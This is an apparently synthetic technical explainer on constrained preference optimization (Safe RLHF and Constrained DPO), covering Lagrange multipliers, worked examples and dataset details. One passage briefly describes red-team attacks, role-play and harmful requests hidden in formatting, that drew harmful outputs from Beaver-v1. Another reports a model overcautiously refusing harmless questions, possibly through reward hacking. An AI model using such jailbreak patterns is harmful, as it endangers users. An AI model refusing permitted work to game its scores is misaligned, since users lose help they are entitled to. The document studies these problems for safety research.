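# Constrained Direct Preference Optimization with an Iteratively Updated Lagrange Multiplier

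## Background: rewards, costs, preferences and the Lagrange multiplier

Constrained direct preference optimization aims to fine-tune a language model to give answers that are as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmfulness under a limit set by the developer. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other, without reinforcement learning. To handle the limit, it uses a Lagrange multiplier from constrained optimization, a non-negative number λ that determines how much weight harmfulness gets relative to helpfulness. The training procedure raises λ when the answers are too harmful on average and lowers it when their average harmfulness is below the limit.

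The problem came to language models from safe reinforcement learning. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a 7-billion-parameter model under a cost limit. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) kept the problem, replaced PPO with repeated rounds of DPO, and named the result Constrained DPO. Later methods search for λ in other ways but use the same mathematics and much of the same data.

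### Separate scores for help and harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators say which of two responses they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses, to those preferences and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A single score has to reflect everything the annotators care about, which is difficult for some requests. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate answer is helpful in the narrow sense that it addresses the question, but it is also extremely harmful. An annotator who must give a single preference between that answer and a refusal has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and another annotator may weigh them differently.

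Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rank each pair for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other modestly more often on these separate questions (69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety) than when they gave one overall preference (61.65%). In the larger BeaverTails dataset, agreement on the separate rankings was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the level that Dai and colleagues measured for the overall preference. The two projects labeled different responses, so the comparison is loose, but separate questions clearly do not make the judgments easy. The better argument for separation is that a developer with two scores can choose the trade-off after annotation and change it without paying for new labels.

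The learned reward model r(x, y) scores how helpful response y is to prompt x. The learned cost model c(x, y) scores how harmful the response is, with positive values for unsafe responses and negative values for safe ones.

### The constrained alignment problem

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and in this role it goes by the name of policy, written π. Training starts from a reference model π_ref, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The constrained alignment problem is then

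$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le C_{\mathrm{limit}},$$

where the averages run over prompts from the training distribution and responses from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient β sets how much drift costs. The penalty has a practical purpose, since a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and a policy that wanders far away can collect high scores for bad answers.

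This constraint is weaker than the one Dai and colleagues first proposed, which required a cost of at most zero for every response the model might give. They found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) do the same for the same reason in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also starts from this problem, including the KL penalty, but its method keeps the model's weights frozen and makes the trade-off while the model generates text.

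### From preferences to the DPO loss

Scores have to come from somewhere, and annotators supply only comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another to depend on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one scores 2 points higher, its probability is 0.88. Developers fit a reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable.

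Because only differences between scores matter, adding the same amount to every response's score changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this holds even when the added amount varies from prompt to prompt, and that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for rewards, but it matters for costs because the constraint compares the average cost with a fixed number. A cost model fitted only to comparisons could place its costs anywhere relative to that number. Dai and colleagues fix the zero point by having annotators also label each response as safe or unsafe. An extra term in the cost model's loss then pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. This amounts to comparing every response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary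 between safe and unsafe and has cost zero.

DPO removes the reinforcement learning from what follows. Leave the constraint aside for a moment and suppose the reward is known. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The penalized objective for that prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, which is called exponential tilting. The tilt is strong when β is small and becomes negligible as β grows.

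The formula is no use directly, because the partition function Z(x) sums over every possible response. Taking logarithms turns it around and expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it. What remains is a preference probability written in terms of two language models. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and asking for the policy under which the recorded preferences are most probable gives the DPO loss, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one:

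$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each gradient step raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers the probability of rejected ones, most strongly on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. The policy generates no new text during training. The equivalence with the original problem holds only if the reference model gives every response some probability, the policy is flexible enough to match π*, and there is enough preference data, generated as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, to recover the reward up to a shift.

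### The Lagrangian and the dual function

DPO handles one reward and has no place for a limit. The Lagrangian makes room for one by charging for cost inside the objective:

$$J(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-C_{\mathrm{limit}}\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a fixed λ, the term λC_limit is constant, and the rest is the familiar penalized objective with the combined score r − λc in place of the reward. The optimum, π*_λ, is therefore the same tilted distribution with the combined score in the exponent.

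The dual function g(λ) is the value of J at that optimum, the best anyone can do when harm has the price λ. Working it out gives

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]+\lambda\,C_{\mathrm{limit}},$$

with Z_λ the partition function for the combined score. For every λ, g(λ) is at least as large as the answer to the constrained problem. The reason is short: a policy that respects the limit has a bracket in J that is zero or negative, so the charge never hurts it, and the maximum over all policies can only be higher still. The lowest point of g is the tightest of these upper bounds.

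If the objective is concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere, and the constraint preserves this concavity, then the lowest point equals the constrained answer, a property called strong duality, and a finite λ attains it. Liu and colleagues show that the objective's second derivative with respect to each response's probability is −β/π(y|x), which is negative, and that the average cost is linear in those probabilities. The objective is therefore concave in the probabilities, but it is generally not concave in a neural network's weights.

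The other requirement is Slater's condition, which Boyd and Vandenberghe state in *Convex Optimization* with a strict inequality. Here it means that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. Liu and colleagues require only a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit by at most some positive ε, which could hold even if no policy satisfies the constraint. They refer to a strictly feasible solution in the next sentence, so they evidently omitted a minus sign.

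What remains is a search for the lowest point of a function of one variable, and its slope turns out to be simple:

$$\frac{dg}{d\lambda}=C_{\mathrm{limit}}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_\lambda}[c(x,y)].$$

Changing λ affects J directly, and indirectly by shifting the best policy. The indirect effect is zero to first order because π*_λ already maximizes J, so a small change in the policy leaves J almost unchanged. The first-order change in J therefore comes only from the direct effect, which equals the limit minus the average cost.

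Suppose the policy breaks the limit. Its average cost is above C_limit, the slope is negative, and the lowest point of g lies at a larger λ. A downhill step therefore raises λ. Harm becomes more expensive, the combined scores of costly responses fall, and the next policy gives those responses less probability. When the policy has slack, the signs reverse and λ comes down, though never below zero. With step size α, the multiplier update is

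$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-C_{\mathrm{limit}})\big).$$

Finding π*_λ for each new λ takes the most compute. Safe RLHF uses PPO for this. DPO cannot directly replace PPO because, as Du and colleagues point out, annotators compared responses separately on helpfulness and harm, never on r − λc. Constrained DPO therefore uses the reward and cost models to relabel the preferred response in each stored pair.

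### An example with two responses

A small example that can be solved by hand has one prompt and two possible responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. Let β be 1 and the cost limit be 0. Response A has reward 2 and cost 4, so it is helpful but unsafe. Response B has reward 0 and cost −2, so it is safe but unhelpful.

The combined scores are 2 − 4λ for A and 2λ for B. The best policy chooses A with probability σ(2 − 6λ), so its average cost is 6σ(2 − 6λ) − 2.

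| λ | Probability of A | Average reward | Average cost | g(λ) | Slope of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.28 | 1.43 | −3.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.73 | 0.78 | −1.73 |
| 0.449 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −1.89 | 1.33 | 1.89 |

With λ at 0, the policy picks A with probability 0.88 and far exceeds the cost limit. With λ at 1, it almost never picks A and gives up nearly all the reward to be safer than the limit requires. The average cost equals the limit when A has probability 1/3. That requires 2 − 6λ = −ln 2, so λ = (2 + ln 2)/6, or about 0.449. The policy then has an average reward of 0.667 and a KL penalty of 0.057, which leaves 0.610, the same as g(λ). Strong duality holds because the policy that always answers B has an average cost of −2, well inside the limit. If the limit were −2, only that policy would satisfy it, with no slack, and no finite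 λ would produce it.

The multiplier update converges quickly here. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, λ goes to 0.328, then 0.433, then 0.446. But each step requires the exact optimal policy and its exact average cost, and neither is available for a real language model.

The combined scores of A and B tie at λ = 1/3. There the policy chooses each half the time, as the reference model does, and the average cost is 1, still over the limit. The right λ is therefore larger than 1/3, so B scores higher than A, but the right policy still chooses A a third of the time. Because β is 1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the probability of A in the table is also the probability that A is preferred to B under the Bradley-Terry model applied to the combined scores.

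The example also shows the weakness of limiting only the average cost. The optimal policy meets the limit yet gives the unsafe response one time in three, because B's negative cost offsets A's positive one. Under a stricter limit, very safe answers could still offset unsafe ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises the separate objection that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely a trained model is to meet even the average limit, and proposes a constraint that must hold with high probability.

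### The shared data and scoring models

Most of the experiments use material from one group at Peking University. BeaverTails, the older dataset, contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 361,903 pairwise comparisons for each of helpfulness and harmlessness. The questions come largely from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Alpaca-7B wrote the responses. A response counts as safe only if annotators find no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. Safe responses always rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", far more than ordinary chatbot use would produce, so an average cost measured on these prompts describes behavior under provocation.

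Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, followed with a dataset of 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labeled question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and humans and AI systems annotated the data together, using 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. The dataset includes both separate rankings and a single overall verdict. A Llama 2 model trained on the separate rankings beat the original model on harmlessness in 94.0% of cases, compared with 88.6% for one trained on the single verdict. The gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone, because the first model was trained with Safe RLHF and the second with ordinary RLHF.

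The group also released scoring models under the name Beaver. The version 1.0 card for PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model* lists PKU-SafeRLHF as the training data, but Liu and colleagues, who used the version 1.0 reward and cost models as their reward and cost functions, say those models were trained on BeaverTails. PKU-Alignment later released *beaver-7b-unified-cost*, which appears to be the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three of their training rounds and used for evaluation.

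Reward and cost models make errors. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the reward model agreed with annotators on 78.13% of held-out comparisons. The cost model put 95.62% of responses on the correct side of zero but ordered only about 74% of pairs correctly, and the figures for the unified cost model were 85.83% and 70.44%. Annotators disagree with each other at least as often on such rankings, so much of the error may be noise in the labels. The error still matters for the constraint, because when a paper reports that a policy meets its cost limit, it is reporting the average output of a cost model, which may differ from the harm that people would find in the same responses.

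## Safe RLHF: constrained training with PPO

Safe RLHF trains the policy online. Throughout training, the policy generates new responses, called rollouts, and the reward and cost models score them. Training uses these scores to update both the policy and λ, so the average cost in the λ update always comes from a recent version of the policy. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, which is largely why later methods replaced PPO with DPO.

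### Training the cost model

Dai and colleagues build the cost model from LLaMA-7B by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They train it on pairs of responses that annotators have both ranked for harm and labeled as safe or unsafe. Let y₊ be the more harmful response in a pair and y₋ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

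$$L_C=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_+)-c(x,y_-)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_+\,c(x,y_+)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_-\,c(x,y_-)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the ranking, and the other two are the label terms that fix the zero point. Suppose the cost model gives an unsafe response a cost of 5 and a safe one a cost of 3. The ranking is correct, so its term adds only 0.13 to the loss, but the safe response's cost is positive when it should be negative, and the total loss is 3.18. Subtracting 4 from both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.13 and reduces the total to 0.75.

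The label terms have the same form as logistic regression, so σ(c) is roughly the probability that an annotator would call the response unsafe. A cost of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a cost of −3 to about 5%. Very safe responses offset unsafe ones in an average, so an average cost of −3 does not mean that 5% of responses are unsafe.

The rankings also affect the quality of the cost signal. In the BeaverTails experiments, Ji and colleagues used the same constrained PPO procedure but replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. The model trained with the ranked cost model won 82.57% of the harmlessness comparisons, against 64.50% when the cost was the highest of the 14 classifier probabilities and 59.07% when it was their mean. They reason that a response in several harm categories is not necessarily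 worse than a response in only one.

### One training step

In each step, the policy generates two responses to every prompt in a batch. The sampling temperature is 1.2, which makes unlikely words somewhat more common than under the model's own probabilities. The reward model and the cost model then each give every complete response one score.

The KL penalty applies to every token. Dai and colleagues subtract half of it from the reward and add the other half to the cost. Summed over a whole response, the two quantities are

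$$\hat r=r-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},\qquad \hat c=c+\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

PPO also needs an estimate of which tokens led to a better or worse result than expected. Additional networks, called critics, predict the reward and the cost from the text so far, and the advantage is the outcome minus the prediction. The policy update raises the probability of tokens with a high reward advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a high cost advantage. PPO keeps updates small by clipping the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the policy generated it, here to between 0.9 and 1.1.

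The loss for the policy combines a reward part L_R and a cost part L_C^PPO, each of which is PPO's clipped objective with a minus sign in front:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left(L_R-\lambda L_C^{\mathrm{PPO}}\right).$$

The weights on reward and cost are then 1/(1+λ) and λ/(1+λ), which add up to one, so a large λ does not produce enormous gradients. The even split of the KL penalty now makes sense. Apart from the clipping, the policy is maximizing

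$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

in which the penalty for drifting has the same coefficient whatever λ is.

This differs slightly from the Lagrangian in the background section. Multiplying through by 1+λ gives the combined score r − λc with a KL coefficient of β(1+λ)/2, which equals β only when λ is 1. A larger λ therefore gives cost more weight and also penalizes distance from the reference model more heavily relative to the combined score. Dai and colleagues state their constrained problem without a KL term and add the penalty only in training, so the difference is not a mistake. But it means that the same λ generally defines different policies in Safe RLHF and in a DPO method.

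The clipping of the cost term is more doubtful. PPO's objective takes the smaller of a clipped and an unclipped term, which is cautious for a quantity the policy should increase but has the opposite effect for cost, which the policy should decrease. If a token has a positive cost advantage, the loss as printed keeps pushing the token's probability down after the ratio has fallen below 0.9, and stops pushing it down if the ratio has risen above 1.1. Combining the reward and cost advantages into one number before clipping would avoid the problem.

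Another term in the loss trains the policy on the Alpaca instruction data so that it keeps its general ability to follow instructions.

Then comes the multiplier. The update acts on the logarithm of λ:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar c_k-C_{\mathrm{limit}}\big),$$

where c̄_k is a moving average of recent cost-model scores. The extra factor λ_k comes from the chain rule, since the derivative of λ(c̄ − C_limit) with respect to ln λ is λ(c̄ − C_limit). Taking exponentials shows that each update multiplies λ by a positive number, so λ can approach zero but never reach it. The usual form of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documents, instead uses the additive update given in the background section.

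The two rules behave differently away from λ = 1. For small steps, the logarithmic rule changes λ by about αλ² times the cost gap. With α = 0.04 and a policy whose average cost is 2 above the limit, a λ of 0.5 rises only to 0.52, while a λ of 5 rises to about 7.5. The additive rule would add 0.08 in both cases. Under the logarithmic rule, λ therefore rises slowly from a small value when the policy becomes unsafe again, but can grow quickly once it is large.

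In either form, the method updates λ before PPO has found the best policy for the current value, so the measured cost gap only approximates the slope of the dual function. The moving average reduces noise but adds delay. If λ keeps rising while the policy is still adapting to earlier increases, the policy can end up safer than the limit requires. λ then has to come back down, so we should expect some oscillation around the limit.

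### From Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3

Dai and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, starting from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Each round contained many multiplier updates. Before each round's PPO training, the latest model generated three to six different responses to each prompt, annotators ranked and labeled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on this data. Each round's final policy became the reference model for the next, so the KL penalty limited drift within a round but not across all three.

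The first round used existing collections of safety prompts. Before the second and third rounds, members of the research team attacked the latest model and added the kinds of prompts that had worked. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or to argue for the advantages of something harmful. Others placed a harmful request inside a formatting instruction. In response to one of these, Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official. Some failures were only partial, as when Beaver-v1 declined to name the ideal murder weapon but discussed suitable weapons while explaining its refusal.

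The settings changed between rounds as well:

| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the instruction-data loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safe/unsafe labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The prompts covered the 14 harm categories and included a held-out tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase, so this is a large improvement on prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

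Helpfulness also improved. Dai and colleagues had human evaluators and GPT-4 compare the models in pairs, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, ratings rose by 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness in the human comparisons, and by 244.91 and 268.31 in the GPT-4 comparisons. On the standard Elo scale, the human figures correspond to Beaver-v3 beating Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Beaver-v3 later became a baseline for DPO methods, including the one by Du and colleagues.

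The results across rounds fit an adaptive multiplier. Costs fell in the first two rounds, and in the third the responses moved toward higher reward while most kept costs below zero. Dai and colleagues attribute this shift to λ. They say the model was already safe enough that training no longer had to push for more safety. But the prompts, scoring models and settings also changed between rounds, and there was no three-round run without an adaptive λ for comparison, so the results are good evidence for the full pipeline but much weaker evidence for the multiplier rule.

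The cost model's accuracy on the safety labels also fell by about ten percentage points after the first round, so the zero point of cost became less reliable as the policy became safer. Accuracy probably fell because the remaining unsafe responses were harder to recognize, since the obvious ones had become rare and the red-team prompts targeted subtle failures.

The average cost also depends on how the model generates text. The constraint applies to sampled responses, but Dai and colleagues compare the four models' costs in plots that use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Greedy decoding can make a model look safer than it was under the sampling used in training. In the BeaverTails experiments, Ji and colleagues found that their constrained model sometimes gave unsafe answers at a temperature of 1.0, including one to a question about self-harm, and that lowering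 the temperature to 0.001 made its answers much safer.

### Fixed weights or an adaptive multiplier

Reward shaping is a simpler alternative to Safe RLHF in which the developer trains on r − νc with a fixed weight ν instead of updating the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but their gains were still smaller than those of Safe RLHF.

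The failure of the extreme weights is unsurprising, but the result for the moderate ones is harder to explain, because in theory a fixed weight can do as well as an updated one. In the two-response example from the background section, training with the weight fixed at 0.449 gives exactly the policy that the multiplier update eventually reaches. The same holds for the general problem when strong duality applies and the optimizer finds the best policy for each weight.

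One possible explanation is that the best weight was not among the seven. Another is that PPO does not reach the best policy, but finds a better one when the weight changes during training than when it stays constant. The scale of the objective may also have contributed, because the reward-shaping formula has no equivalent of the 1/(1+λ) factor. A higher ν therefore makes the whole score larger relative to the KL penalty and allows more drift. Adding a run that uses Safe RLHF's own normalized loss, with λ fixed at the value the adaptive run settled on, would separate these explanations.

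The practical argument for adapting λ is stronger. The right weight depends on the scales of the reward and cost models, which change whenever the developer retrains them, and finding it by trial and error takes a full PPO run for each candidate. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that accept images. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B from several starting values of λ, keeping λ fixed in some runs and updating it in others. The results with a fixed λ depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. When λ was updated, the final models won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value.

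Separate annotation also contributes to Safe RLHF's results. In the BeaverTails experiments, a model that Ji and colleagues trained with ordinary PPO on a single overall preference won 65.07% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 68.64% on harmlessness. The Safe RLHF model won 85.57% and 82.57%. As in the PKU-SafeRLHF comparison, both the labels and the training algorithm changed, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the multiplier.

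### Compute, over-caution and stability

The equations imply six networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, the cost model, and a critic for each of the two scores. The reward and cost models are the same size as the policy. If the critics are too, the weights alone take about 84 GB at 7 billion parameters each and two bytes per parameter, which is more than fits on one 80 GB GPU. The policy and the critics also need memory for gradients and optimizer states. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model during training.

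Dai and colleagues do not report how many GPUs they used, though they describe the financial costs as substantial. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran Safe RLHF on newer base models as a baseline for their own method. Training LLaMA-3.1-8B with Safe RLHF took 19 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while two simple DPO baselines took one hour each on the same hardware.

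Those hours of training made the model considerably safer. On the Beaver cost model, with the sign reversed so that higher is safer, the Safe RLHF version of LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 5.44, while the two DPO baselines scored −1.59 and −0.45. Neither baseline adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, so the comparison does not show what a constrained form of DPO could achieve in less time.

The same model was also overcautious, refusing 21.2% of harmless factual questions, compared with 6.5% and 6.7% for the DPO baselines. Liang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a policy earns good scores in a way its developers did not intend, here by refusing too often. The average cost of −5.44 is well below either limit that Dai and colleagues used. With that much slack, λ should fall and the policy should recover some helpfulness, unless the reward model also scores refusals highly. In a small human evaluation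 that pooled rankings from more than three people per question, Safe RLHF ranked last of four methods on helpfulness and second on harmlessness.

Critics also call PPO-based training unstable. The most direct evidence of this in Safe RLHF comes from *Safe RLHF-V*, written partly by members of the group that developed the original method. The paper reports that training with images was highly unstable and that the plain multiplier update could make the model collapse. It therefore uses an additive update with an upper bound on λ. In its training curves, λ climbs quickly to the bound and stays there while the policy becomes safer. λ then oscillates with reward and cost, and finally declines to zero.

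That last stage is odd given the theory, in which a λ of zero is optimal only if the policy with the best penalized reward meets the cost limit even when the objective ignores cost. PPO learns only from responses that the policy generates, so it may instead have stopped encountering the unsafe but high-reward responses that would have raised λ again.

With the bound in place, the trained models beat their starting points on both helpfulness and safety in every case across three base models and five benchmarks, according to GPT-4o. They were often less safe than models trained for safety alone. On the BeaverTails-V benchmark, for example, Safe RLHF-V won 57.9% of safety comparisons with LLaVA-1.5-7B, while PPO trained only on safety preferences won 95.7%. The method gives up some safety by design, because it maximizes helpfulness under a limit. The paper presents the collapse as a problem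 of the multimodal setting, however, and contrasts it with training on text alone.

The evidence of instability is less direct for text. Liang and colleagues trained one model toward a preference and another against it, then took the difference between their weights. They did this with three random seeds and compared the directions of the differences. For helpfulness, the average cosine similarity between seeds was 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO, where 1 means an identical direction. PPO therefore reached different weights from run to run, but different weights can still produce similar behavior, and these runs used ordinary PPO without a cost limit.

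Their Safe RLHF run on Mistral-7B is more worrying, because its helpfulness score fell to −3.69, the lowest of the five methods they compared on that model. Reward Soup, which trains separate PPO models for helpfulness and harmlessness and averages their weights, fell to −1.81 on the same base model. Reward Soup has no multiplier, so PPO, its settings or the reward model probably caused at least part of the drop.

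## Constrained DPO: relabel, retrain, adjust the multiplier

A DPO run can use only one value of λ. Constrained DPO, which Liu and colleagues posted in March 2024, therefore runs DPO to completion with the current λ, measures how harmful the resulting model is, changes λ, and runs DPO again.

### The algorithm

The developer supplies a set of stored response pairs, a reference model, a reward model, a cost model, a starting value for λ and a step size α. Before the first round, the reward and cost models score every stored response. Each round then has five steps:

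1. Compute the combined score r − λc of every stored response, using the current λ, and mark the response with the higher combined score in each pair as preferred.
2. Train the policy on these labels with the ordinary DPO loss.
3. Generate new responses with the trained policy, score them, and calculate their average reward and average cost.
4. Save the policy together with the two averages.
5. Add α times the difference between the average cost and the cost limit to λ.

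After the last round, the algorithm discards every saved policy whose average cost was at or above the limit. It returns the remaining policy with the highest average reward.

These steps carry out the descent on the dual function from the background section, using a DPO-trained policy in place of the exact optimal policy. Unlike Safe RLHF, constrained DPO completes a full training run at each value of λ before updating it. The measured cost gap should therefore be closer to the true slope, but each update takes far more compute.

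Scoring the stored responses in advance saves computation, because relabeling the pairs when λ changes takes only a little arithmetic on the saved scores. Liu and colleagues trained on 15,000 pairs, so each scoring model had to process 30,000 responses once.

### Why the human labels are not enough

DPO fits the score that generated its labels. Trained on the helpfulness labels from BeaverTails, it approximates the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, which is the solution for λ = 0. Trained on the harmlessness labels, it approximates a policy that avoids cost and ignores reward. The solution to the constrained problem usually lies between these two policies.

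Combining the two sets of labels does not solve this. If one response is both more helpful and less harmful, it has the higher combined score for every λ, so the correct label is obvious. But in many red-teaming pairs, the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. The correct label then depends on how much more helpful and how much more harmful it is, while human labels give only the direction of each difference. Two pairs can therefore have identical human labels and still need opposite labels for the same λ.

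The reward and cost models supply the missing sizes. The human labels then affect the policy only through these models, so any systematic error in them carries over into the training labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation, since one attraction of DPO is that it needs no explicit model of preferences.

Some later methods avoid training separate reward and cost models. *SafeDPO* (2025) swaps the labels of a pair when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then trains with a slightly modified DPO loss. It also needs no newly generated responses. Unlike the combined score, however, safe/unsafe labels can't distinguish a slightly harmful answer from an extremely harmful one. Du and colleagues keep the multiplier and train on the cost labels directly, using a DPO model trained on the helpfulness labels for information about reward.

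### Flip points

Call the more helpful response in a pair A and the other one B. Let Δr be A's reward minus B's, and Δc be A's cost minus B's. A has the higher combined score when

$$\Delta r>\lambda\,\Delta c.$$

If A is also more harmful, so that Δc is positive, the label changes at

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{flip}}=\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta c}.$$

A is the preferred response when λ is below this flip point, and B is preferred when λ is above it. If A is less harmful than B, the label is the same for every non-negative λ.

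The table illustrates this with three pairs. Each of the last three columns gives the preferred response at one value of λ, followed by A's combined score minus B's.

| Pair | Δr | Δc | Flip point | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | B (−0.5) | A (0.5) | B (−0.1) |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | B (−3.0) | B (−1.0) | B (−2.2) |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | A (2.0) | A (2.4) | A (2.16) |

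In all three pairs, annotators would ideally mark A as more helpful and B as safer. Yet when λ is 0.3, pair 1 should be labeled A and pair 2 should be labeled B, because A's extra harm is twice as large in pair 2 as in pair 1.

Start with λ at 0.5, a step size of 0.04 and a cost limit of 0, the values that Liu and colleagues used. The policy trains on the labels B, B and A. Suppose its responses then have an average cost of −5, so it is safer than the limit requires. The update is

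$$0.5+0.04\times(-5)=0.3,$$

which takes λ below the flip point of pair 1. In the next round, the policy learns to prefer the more helpful and more harmful response in that pair. Suppose the average cost rises to 3. The update then gives

$$0.3+0.04\times 3=0.42,$$

and pair 1 flips back to B.

The labels are now the same as in the first round, although λ is 0.42 instead of 0.5. If training starts from the same model with the same random seed, it produces the same policy again, with an average cost of −5. λ then goes through 0.22, 0.34, 0.46, 0.26 and 0.38 before returning to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. The average cost is always either −5 or 3, never 0. The algorithm would return the policy with a cost of −5 because only that policy meets the limit.

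This happens because the policy depends on λ only through the labels, and the labels change only at flip points. Three pairs with three flip points allow four sets of labels. Once λ exceeds 1.5, every label is B, and raising λ further has no effect. With 15,000 pairs the jumps are much smaller, but there is still a value of λ above which raising it has no effect. The jumps come from using hard labels. The method's theory calls for labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which change gradually with λ.

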